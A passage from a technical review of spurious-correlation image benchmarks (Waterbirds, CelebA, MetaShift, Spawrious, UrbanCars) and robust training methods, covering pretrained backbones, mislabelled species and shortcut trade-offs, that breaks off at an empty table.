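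Yang and colleagues also conclude that supervised pretraining mostly beats self-supervised pretraining. Its advantage is small for ResNet-50, and self-supervised pretraining does better for ViT-B when both kinds of pretraining use ImageNet-1K. Averaged over three datasets and three methods, ViT-B scored 58.0% with DINO and 49.8% with supervised pretraining.

Their third conclusion, that larger pretraining sets give better results, depends on the architecture. The averages below exclude NICO++ because some of its test groups seem to have only three or four images. On Waterbirds and CheXpert, ViT-B's average over the three methods rose from 60.8% with ImageNet-1K to 70.2% with ImageNet-21K and 73.4% with SWAG. ResNet-50's went from 71.2% to 70.5%. Transformers may need more images to learn good features.

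A large pretraining dataset is not enough to ensure good performance. CLIP backbones were pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, yet they did worst on Waterbirds. Unsuitable training settings may have contributed, a problem that Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge for some of their own transformers.

### When larger models need balanced classes

Researchers have disputed the effect of model size on small groups since Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on them. LaBonte and colleagues suspected that class imbalance was obscuring the effect. They fine-tuned six sizes of a pretrained ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT on text. They trained each network until the loss had almost stopped falling, with no early stopping.

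Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the classes were balanced by a suitable method. They gained up to 12 points among models that could fit all their training data, and up to 40 points among those that could not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models showed no clear improvement on the worst group and sometimes did worse. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so it did not show whether worst-group accuracy had improved.

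Pham and colleagues found that pretrained ResNets did not get worse with size. LaBonte and colleagues repeated that experiment with balanced classes and found that scores on Waterbirds improved much more clearly with size. On CelebA, balancing raised the scores at every size but did not change the trend.

Balancing the classes can also make worst-group accuracy collapse. LaBonte and colleagues saw this on CelebA both when they gave the rarer class more weight and when they drew equally from both classes, and they saw it on CivilComments too. Worst-group accuracy ended up no better than without balancing. CelebA and CivilComments have the most unequal classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. Accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds, where the ratio is 3.3 to 1.

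The suspected cause is that the network memorises the smallest group, blond men. In 20 passes through CelebA, ordinary training uses each photograph 20 times. Drawing equally from the blond and non-blond classes raises this to about 67 times for each photograph of a blond person and lowers it to about 12 for each of the others, which gives the network ample opportunity to memorise the 1,387 photographs of blond men. Idrissi and colleagues avoided the collapse by stopping training early.

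LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards majority-class examples until the ratio is 2 or 3 to 1 and then draws equally from both classes. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds, slightly above the 79.9% for equal draws alone, and was also the best method on CivilComments. On CelebA, discarding data until the classes were equal remained better, at 74.1%.

LaBonte and colleagues found that even with balanced classes, the minority group's features nearly always spread more widely along their main direction of variation than those of the majority group in the same class. In nine of twelve runs, the class with the greatest imbalance in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This suggests, but does not show, that the wider spread causes the errors.

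### Vision-language models with no training on the benchmark

CLIP and similar vision-language models can classify benchmark images without any fine-tuning. Such a model has an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which learned from captioned web images to give matching pictures and texts similar lists of numbers. For each class $c$, the user writes a description $t_c$, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model predicts the class whose description is most similar to the image:

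$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \; \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

This zero-shot use avoids the correlation in the benchmark's training set, but the web data used for pretraining has other correlations. According to *SegDebias* (2025), earlier work showed that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, to predict hair colour.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars consists of composite images in which both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong type of car. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

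| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to be newer and to have better training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore chose 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every smaller model with every larger one in its set. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars.

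The UrbanCars loss comes from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, all of which Google trained on its WebLI collection. They make up five of the 11 sets. When recalculated from the published scores, the average change with the larger model is a loss of 14.9 points in those five sets and a gain of 1.5 in the other six. Scores also vary irregularly with size. Four CLIP models trained on the same two billion images scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. These results are good evidence that larger models do not reliably do better on UrbanCars, but not that they generally do worse.

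Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context. When the background and the second object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. When both conflicted with the car, it fell to 0.16, while the correlation between training-set size and accuracy stayed at about 0.54. This fits their explanation, but a direct test would show the same models the cars without their surroundings. The wording of the descriptions also matters, since using a standard set of 80 templates raised the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 0.05 to 0.19.

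They also credit careful selection of training data with a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars. That figure compares models trained on a curated set of two billion images (78.7%) and an unfiltered set of similar size (54.1%), but the architectures also differ. In a closer comparison, models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same one-billion-image collection both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the filtered version had a large advantage, at 81.1% to 52.7%.

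The best zero-shot model, a SigLIP, scored 89.2% on the worst group in CelebA and 86.4% on the worst group in UrbanCars. Its CelebA score is about equal to the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got by training ResNet-50 with group DRO and full group labels. Luck probably raised the SigLIP score, since it is the best of 194 models on the test set, and the web-scale training data may well include some of the same celebrity photographs. Even so, CelebA is now a weak test of whether a large pretrained model needs robust training. ImageNet accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model, since three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet ranged from 31.2% to 86.4% on UrbanCars.

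### Comparing methods across backbones

Scores from different backbones cannot be compared to judge training methods. In the Waterbirds results of Yang and colleagues, DFR beats ERM on both the CLIP and SWAG transformers, but ERM with SWAG beats DFR with CLIP by 5.3 points.

The size of a method's advantage over ERM also varies with the pretrained model. DFR gained 50.9 points over ERM with the CLIP transformer and 5.9 with the SWAG transformer. JTT gained 7.3 points with the standard ResNet-50 but scored 1.5 points below ERM with SWAG. That 1.5-point deficit could be chance, but JTT's benefit was clearly smaller with SWAG than with the ResNet-50.

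Recent work on DINO-type backbones gives similar results. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2 models on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. Using only the centre of each picture, a model with 21 million parameters scored 80.2% and one with 1.1 billion scored 72.6%. With DFR, however, the score rose from 86.1% for the 21-million-parameter model to 90.1% for one with 86 million. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), whose backbones include a DINO transformer, tested a simpler change, which was to transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This improved both DFR and AFR, a related method, on Waterbirds, but it lowered AFR's average group accuracy on CelebA by 0.8 points.

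Some results do transfer between pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested more than one vision-language backbone with its method for removing the influence of backgrounds, and found very similar gains on Waterbirds. The method did almost equally well when every training bird appeared on its matching background. Still, a method's ranking on ResNet-50 is reasonable evidence only for that model, and whether the ranking holds for others has to be tested.

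Using the same backbone makes a comparison fair, but it does not show how much of the score is due to the method. The natural baseline for measuring this is the pretrained backbone, left unchanged, with a new last layer. On Waterbirds, this baseline scores 88.2% with ResNet-50 and 94.0% with ConvNeXt Large, so a new method that reached 94% with ConvNeXt Large would have added nothing to the pretrained features.

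## How realistic are Waterbirds and CelebA?

Strong pretrained features are one reason to be cautious about high scores on Waterbirds. Another is that Sagawa and colleagues composed every image in the dataset, and their choices affect which conclusions carry over to ordinary photographs.

### What is artificial in Waterbirds?

Pasting a bird onto a new scene can leave hard edges, mismatched lighting and birds of implausible size. The Background Challenge, a set of ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, gives an idea of how much these flaws affect accuracy. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for an ordinary ResNet-50 on three versions of it. The network is right on 96.3% of the original photographs, 89.8% when the background is swapped for another from the same class, and 75.6% when the background is random. Pasting itself probably causes much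 of the first drop, of 6.5 points, because the background still suggests the right class.

The training and test images in Waterbirds are both made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so a network can adapt to the traces of pasting. A sharp outline may also make the bird easier to separate from its surroundings than in a real photograph, which would exaggerate how well a method can learn to use the bird alone.

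Some of the background scenes contain birds of their own. An image labelled "landbird" may therefore also show a waterbird, and a network that predicts "waterbird" may be relying on that second bird rather than the water.

The backgrounds in Waterbirds come from only four scene categories, so settings such as rooftops are missing. Water and forest should be easy to tell apart, which favours methods that have to guess the groups. But the background label records the scene's category, which may not match what is visible. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) describes "water" images full of vegetation or sand and "land" images with large areas of water. Its method runs group DRO on guessed groups, and on Waterbirds it beat group DRO with the official group labels. The paper tentatively attributes this to the official labels. If that is right, Waterbirds understates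 the value of accurate group labels.

The 95% correlation is also a design choice. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised it, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) fell steeply. How badly ERM fails and how much a remedy can improve on it therefore depend on the strength of the correlation, which is usually unknown in real data.

Waterbirds also has only one spurious attribute, which is known and has two values, so group labels look like a more complete solution than they are. On a digit dataset that Shrestha and colleagues built with seven misleading properties, every method that used attribute labels did worse than ERM. The balanced validation set in Waterbirds makes DFR look better than it is, and may do the same for some methods said to need no group labels.

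### The case for composed images

Researchers who control the images can identify why a network fails. If it recognises a gull on the ocean but not the same gull in front of bamboo, the background must be responsible, because nothing else has changed. Kirichenko and colleagues relied on this when they moved the test birds onto a plain grey background.

Unedited photographs rarely allow such a conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, used the original CUB photographs to test language models that accept images. They used fine-tuning to correct 500 of a model's mistakes about whether a bird belongs to land or water, then tested it on other photographs of the same species. The model was right on 80.6% of waterbirds photographed on land but 60.9% of those photographed on water, the reverse of the usual pattern.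 The background may have caused this, but birds on water may also be more distant or half submerged. Masking everything except the bird raised overall accuracy from 85.2% to 87.8%, which supports a background effect but doesn't explain the whole gap.

Composing images also allows larger test groups. If the test set had the training set's proportions, an accuracy of 91.4% on waterbirds on land would have a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 1.1. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues could only move more of the existing sentence pairs into the validation and test sets. They also published the script that generates Waterbirds, so others can change the backgrounds or the correlation. A new run will not reproduce the original images exactly, however.

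### Three landbirds labelled as waterbirds

Some class labels in Waterbirds are wrong, even though its creators controlled how the images were made. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported that some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) identify these species as the western wood pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

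None of these sounds much like a waterbird, but all three names contain "tern", as part of "western" or "eastern". *Just Train Twice* reproduces the list of waterbirds, which includes terns. Most likely, a text search for "tern" also matched these longer words.

*Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) gives CUB's size as 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species. At that average, the three mislabelled species would account for roughly 177 images, which is only 1.5% of the dataset but nearly 7% of the images labelled "waterbird". In the test set, about 43 of the 642 "waterbirds on land" would really be landbirds on land.

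A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on that group. Several of the best methods score 93% or 94%, so differences between them may partly reflect how they classify towhees and meadowlarks. The ConvNeXt that reached 97.2% must have learned to classify many of these landbirds as waterbirds, because they are mislabelled that way in the training data.

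*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an earlier finding that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably do no harm in Waterbirds, since a gull mislabeled as another species of gull is still labeled a waterbird.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the species labels in Waterbirds and removed images with extra birds in the background. ERM reached 80.8% on the worst group of the corrected dataset, which they present as an increase from 60%. But they took the 60% from Sagawa and colleagues instead of rerunning ERM on the original dataset with the same training settings. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM on the uncorrected dataset through careful tuning alone. Removing 43 wrongly labelled test images could raise a score of 60% to about 64% at most, so the rest of the increase must come from changes in training or from the removal of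 other images.

In a cleaner comparison by Jo, Kim and Chae, correcting the labels raised group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1% and their own method from 90.8% to 95.1%. Group DRO reached only 89.3% on the version corrected by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, so scores on different corrected versions of Waterbirds are not interchangeable either. Neither paper reran JTT or DFR, so it is unclear whether the correction would change the ranking of the best-known methods. The test set that Wang, Wu and colleagues built in 2026 repeats the original error by listing all three species as waterbirds.

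### What happens when more labels are wrong?

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors by flipping each training label with a fixed probability. The table gives worst-group accuracy. AFR gives high-loss images more weight when it refits the last layer, KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours, and POTER is the method the paper introduces.

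| Dataset and method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
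| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group DRO lost about 18 points on Waterbirds when only 10% of the labels were wrong. The group sizes suggest why. Flipping 10% of labels marks about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds and leaves only about 50 real waterbirds on land correctly labeled. A minority group formed from these labels would be 87% landbirds. Methods that look for high-loss examples have a similar problem, because a wrong label produces a high loss just as an unusual background does.

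POTER weights training images using their pretrained features instead of their loss. Within each class, it compares these features with those of the minority groups in the validation set. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one collection of points into another by moving weight the least total distance. This calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which is larger if giving that image more weight would make the two collections harder to match. The image's training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" gets little weight because its features are far from those of real waterbirds on land.

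POTER needs a validation set with correct class and group labels, and Waterbirds has an unusually good one. POTER also remained much more accurate than KNN-RAD when only the minority groups had label errors. With 60% of those groups' labels wrong, it scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and KNN-RAD scored 7.5%, presumably because most of an image's neighbours in those groups then had wrong labels too. Randomly flipped labels are still a poor imitation of the errors already in Waterbirds, where every picture of a towhee has the same wrong label, so a network can learn the mistake.

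### When the minority group itself changes

The usual guarantee behind worst-group accuracy assumes that each group looks the same in training and testing. That is a strong assumption when the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae built versions of both datasets that violate it. In their shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in testing. In their shifted CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in training, and all of them do in testing.

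| Method | Waterbirds, usual | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, usual | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, refitted on training images | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo, Kim and Chae's method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Group DRO scores 94.1% on the original Waterbirds with corrected labels and 2.4 points less on the shifted version, which also has corrected labels. Its score on the usual, uncorrected version is lower than both, so comparing that version with the shifted one hides the effect of the shift.

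To allow for such changes, Jo, Kim and Chae extend group DRO. Let $z(x)$ be an image's features just before the final layer and $\ell(z', y)$ the loss when the final layer receives features $z'$. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\right], \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The outer maximum is the same as in group DRO. The inner maximum moves each image's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, so the network must correctly classify a small neighbourhood around every image. The distance is larger for smaller groups. On the usual Waterbirds, it would be about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. In practice, the method takes one gradient step in feature space, shortens it if it exceeds the allowed distance,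 and then updates the group weights and the network.

The results on Waterbirds and CelebA differ because the two shifts are different. Seabirds on water remain in the Waterbirds training set, so the network still learns that gulls are waterbirds. In the shifted CelebA training set, men with glasses are never blond, which makes glasses a new misleading cue. The 30-point drop for group DRO therefore reflects both unfamiliar faces and an extra spurious correlation. Blond men with glasses are also rare in CelebA, so the test group may be small. Even so, a score near 89% on blond men evidently guarantees little about accuracy on blond men who look different from those in training.

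### How accurate would CelebA's labels have to be?

CelebA consists of real photographs, but there is no sharp boundary between dark blond and light brown hair, and a low error rate can make many of the labels in a small group wrong. The test set has 7,535 men labelled "not blond" and 180 labelled "blond". If annotators had called just 1% of the non-blond men blond, about 76 of those 180 labels would be wrong. An error rate of 0.25% would put about 19 wrong labels in the group, and a classifier that judged every man's hair correctly would score 89% on this group. The best methods have scored roughly that since 2019. Labels that are 99% accurate overall would therefore not be accurate enough to rank these methods, although the calculation does not show that label errors caused the plateau.

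### In what sense is the link with gender spurious?

In CelebA's test set, 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men are blond, compared with 24.2% and 2.0% in training. Because blond hair is much more common among women in both sets, using gender when the hair is hard to judge should improve a classifier's average accuracy.

Suppose the lighting in a photograph leaves the hair colour ambiguous, and hair that looks like this is five times as likely if the person is blond as if they are not. For a woman, the training proportions then give odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of "blond". For a man, they give odds of nearly 10 to 1 against. The most accurate guess is therefore "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man, even though the hair looks the same. Some of ERM's errors on blond men thus result from its objective of minimising average loss. Group DRO reduces these errors but lowers average accuracy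 somewhat.

The link between gender and hair colour is spurious in a different sense, because gender is not part of what "blond" means and may not predict hair colour in another population. Relying on it is also arguably unfair, because it makes a man's hair colour harder to recognise than a woman's. Whether a model should ignore backgrounds is similarly debatable, since real waterbirds do tend to be near water. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that human vision also relies on context, and argue against discarding it altogether. The Waterbirds test set is designed so that the background carries no information about the class, so using it doesn't help.

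### Should researchers use CelebA at all?

Bell and colleagues consider CelebA unacceptable for benchmarking because its gender attribute is binary and was assigned by annotators. The label records how a face looked to an annotator, which may differ from the person's own gender, and it excludes anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Renaming it "perceived gender" would be more accurate, but researchers would still be sorting people into two categories without asking them.

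The case for continuing to use CelebA is partly practical. It has far more images than Waterbirds, its faces are not composites, and most methods already have scores on it. Izmailov and colleagues also preferred it to Waterbirds for comparing how well methods learn features. Another argument is fairness. Jo, Kim and colleagues motivate their work partly by the harm that spurious correlations can do in fairness-sensitive decisions, and without gender labels, researchers cannot check whether a classifier makes more errors on men or on women. But fairness is a stronger reason to audit face classifiers in use than to predict blond hair as a routine test of training methods, since any attribute with a similar link to the class would work for that test.

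## What do benchmarks of photographed and generated scenes add?

The alternatives to Waterbirds and CelebA differ mainly in where their images come from. MetaShift, NICO++ and SpuCoAnimals use real photographs sorted by what they show, while Spawrious uses generated images. UrbanCars, like Waterbirds, pastes objects onto scenes, and ImageNet-9 swaps the backgrounds of test photographs.

### Photographs sorted by context

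*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) draws on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated with the objects in each picture. These annotations make it easy to collect every photograph of a cat with a sink, or a dog next to a bench. MetaShift has 12,868 such sets from 410 classes, averaging about 200 photographs each.

To measure how far apart two contexts are, Liang and Zou first link sets $X$ and $Y$ of the same class by the photographs they share:

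$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}.$$

If 60 cat pictures show a sink, 40 show a tap and 30 show both, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. Each set $i$ then gets a position $z_i$, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|z_i - z_j\|^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the overlap between sets $i$ and $j$. Sets with a large overlap therefore end up close together, and a constraint on the spread of the positions keeps them from all collapsing onto one point. The distance $d$ between two contexts is the straight-line distance between their positions. Two sets with no photographs in common can still be close if both overlap with the same other sets.

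Liang and Zou used this distance to make a cat-and-dog task gradually harder. They kept the training cats with sofas or beds and the test set at 129 photographs of dogs with shelves, and changed only the contexts of the training dogs. As the distance between those contexts and the test context grew from 0.44 to 0.71, 1.12 and 1.43, the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) fell from 84.4% to 60.5%, 35.7% and 24.0%. At the two largest distances, the network classified most of the dogs as cats, presumably because it had learned to associate indoor furniture with cats. ERM was the best of five methods at the shortest distance. At the longest, the best method reached 34.1%, classifying about 13 more dogs correctly than ERM.

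The MetaShift task in the comparison by Yang and colleagues is much easier. It has cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes, and its smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training set (196 of 2,276 photographs), compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds. ERM reaches 82.1% accuracy on the worst group, and the best method reaches 85.1%. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, its smallest group has about 75 photographs, so the 3-point gap is about two photographs. When Bell and colleagues reran the comparison, their best method reached 80.0%, less than ERM in the original study.

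A third task is also called MetaShift. *Discover and Cure* (2023) trains on images of cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, then tests on images of both animals with shelves. Luo and colleagues probably used this version, since they include the method from *Discover and Cure* in their comparison. They list 72.8% for DFR and 64.6% for JTT, compared with 81.4% and 82.6% in the study by Yang and colleagues. Their own method, SAGE, reached 79.1%, but this doesn't show that it is worse than ERM, whose 82.1% comes from a different task.

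NICO++ has photographs of 60 classes, all in the same six contexts. For its smaller predecessor, NICO, researchers typed hand-picked phrases into search engines to find objects in particular contexts. NICO++ was originally a test of domain generalisation, which keeps some contexts out of training. Yang and colleagues turned it into a group benchmark by treating each pair of class and context as a group and splitting each group's photographs into training, validation and test sets.

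The 360 possible groups in NICO++ average 174 training images, but the largest has 811 and the smallest has none. The benchmark therefore tests how well a classifier handles scarce combinations of object and context, more than whether it avoids relying on one strong correlation. DFR's worst-group accuracy of 38.0% is hard to compare with the higher scores on Waterbirds, because guessing among 60 classes would give 1.7% and some test groups seem to contain only a few images.

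SpuCoAnimals uses photographs from ImageNet. Each of its four classes of birds and dogs is correlated with a background, strongly enough that ERM fails. A method introduced in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* raised average accuracy on this benchmark from 80.3% to 84.3%, but worst-group accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 9.7%, which is within the variation between runs. A drawback of using ImageNet is that the usual pretrained networks have probably already trained on many of these photographs, with labels that name the exact breed or species.

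### Generated dogs

Collecting enough photographs of corgis in the jungle would be difficult, but an image generator can produce thousands. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. They also varied the dog's fur colour, its pose and the time of day in the text prompts.

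The generator sometimes left out the dog, so Lynch and colleagues used a second model to caption each picture and kept only pictures whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". This filter removes pictures without a dog, but it does not confirm that a dog labelled "corgi" is a corgi. If the generator draws some breeds less accurately in unusual settings, the labels will be least reliable for the pictures that matter most to the benchmark.

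Spawrious has two kinds of correlation. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own typical background, and a small fraction of every breed appears against one shared background. The many-to-many version links a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. The table gives the hard level of each version.

| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
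|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle, some beach | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain, some beach | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow, some beach | desert | mountain, desert | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert, some beach | jungle | mountain, desert | beach, snow |

The training data are split into two environments. In the one-to-one version, 97% of each breed's pictures have its typical background in one environment and 87% in the other. This difference is a clue that the background is unreliable. The beach pictures are another clue, because all four breeds appear in them equally often. At test time, every breed appears against a background that was typical of a different breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background would get every picture wrong.

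The many-to-many version gives the network less help, because no training picture shows a bulldog or dachshund in a setting used for labradors or corgis. The network has to look at the dog to separate a bulldog from a dachshund, but it can tell the two pairs apart perfectly by background. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. In both versions, the test set's combinations of breed and background are missing from training, so Spawrious tests domain generalisation as well as reliance on a spurious correlation.

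The levels differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds. Lynch and colleagues ranked the levels by how badly ERM did on them and offered no theory of why some combinations are harder. The table gives a pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy on the whole test set rather than on the worst group.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
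| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

CORAL and CausIRL, which both penalise differences between the features a network produces in different environments, had the highest averages. The medium many-to-many level was harder than the "hard" one for both methods and for ERM. Group DRO used each environment as a group here, which does not balance breeds and backgrounds. Balancing the breeds would not help either, because they are already equally common.

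Lynch and colleagues chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out training data, where every method scored 98% or 99%. Scores this close are little help in identifying settings that will work when the backgrounds change, so better tuning might improve some of the results.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports worst-group accuracy on the hard levels of Spawrious, treating each pair of breed and location as a group. On the one-to-one version, group DRO reached 80.1% and ERM 55.1%. On the many-to-many version, group DRO reached 40.2% and ERM 34.1%. The best method there, Alavi's own, scored 46.5% on the worst group but 75.2% on average. Reporting only average accuracy on Spawrious can therefore miss a large failure.

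### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9, also known as the Background Challenge, measures how much a classifier relies on backgrounds that nobody chose in advance. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. It has versions with original, same-class and random backgrounds, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes another that shows only the foreground object. The usual score is the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds, because both versions contain the same traces of pasting.

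This difference was 14.2 points for the ResNet-50 tested in *MaskTune*. It was 5.2 points in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A network probably has to learn more about the objects themselves to tell 1,000 classes apart.

ImageNet-9 is less useful for comparing methods that balance groups. Yang and colleagues include it as ImageNetBG, but its 183,006 training photographs have no background labels, so those methods have no attribute to balance. Bell and colleagues found that ERM's accuracy differed little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the worst group was hardly worse than the others. The methods' scores were also close together.

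### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one shortcut, the background, but a real photograph may contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when a method deals with only some of them. The classifier must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a car in the centre, a city or country scene behind it, and a second object on the right. Fire hydrants and stop signs are the city objects, and cows and horses are the country objects.

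The background matches the car in 95% of training images. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. According to the appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the training set has 4,000 images of each class, so only ten images per class have both a misleading background and a misleading object.

The validation and test sets have equal numbers of images in all eight groups. The appendix gives 500 images for each set, but *Inference Dynamics* (2026) gives 1,000. Since 500 does not divide evenly by eight, the appendix may mean 500 per class, which would put 125 test images in each group.

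The class labels contain an error similar to the "tern" mistake in Waterbirds. The appendix lists the Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible as a country car but the coupé version as an urban car. An automatic text search may have caused this, because "Vantage" contains the word "van". The error should matter little, since it affects only one of about 70 country models.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues report accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set, and how far it drops when one or both shortcuts are misleading. The table converts these drops into accuracies, averaged over six runs. Methods with labels for only one shortcut also used only those labels for early stopping.

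| Method | Shortcut labels | Training proportions | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | none in training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group subsampling | background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
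| Group subsampling | object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group subsampling | both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

With labels for the background alone, group DRO raised accuracy by 9.5 points on images with a misleading background but lowered it by 17.3 points on images with a misleading object. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. These changes are too large to be sampling error. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compare the pattern to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

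Labels for both shortcuts avoid the problem, but subsampling to equal groups then leaves only about 80 training images, and accuracy fell in every column except the last. The published drops don't fully reflect this loss. The drop for a misleading background shrank from 15.3 points to 4.7, even though accuracy on those images fell from 82.3% to 66.4%.

Methods that guess the groups have trouble because a network learns the background and object shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT therefore reduced reliance on the background when its first network trained for one pass and on the object when it trained for two. In both cases, accuracy fell below ERM's on images where the other shortcut pointed to the wrong class.

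### Why suppressing one shortcut can hurt

Alavi explains the effect with a model that adds up weighted votes from the car and the two shortcuts. For a feature that agrees with the class in a share $p$ of training examples, logistic regression learns a vote of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each UrbanCars shortcut has $p = 0.95$, which gives a vote of 2.94. Suppose the network can identify the class from the car alone 90% of the time, which gives the car a vote of 2.20. The table shows the total vote for images where the car indicates the correct class. A positive total means a correct prediction.

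| Image | Ordinary training | Background suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
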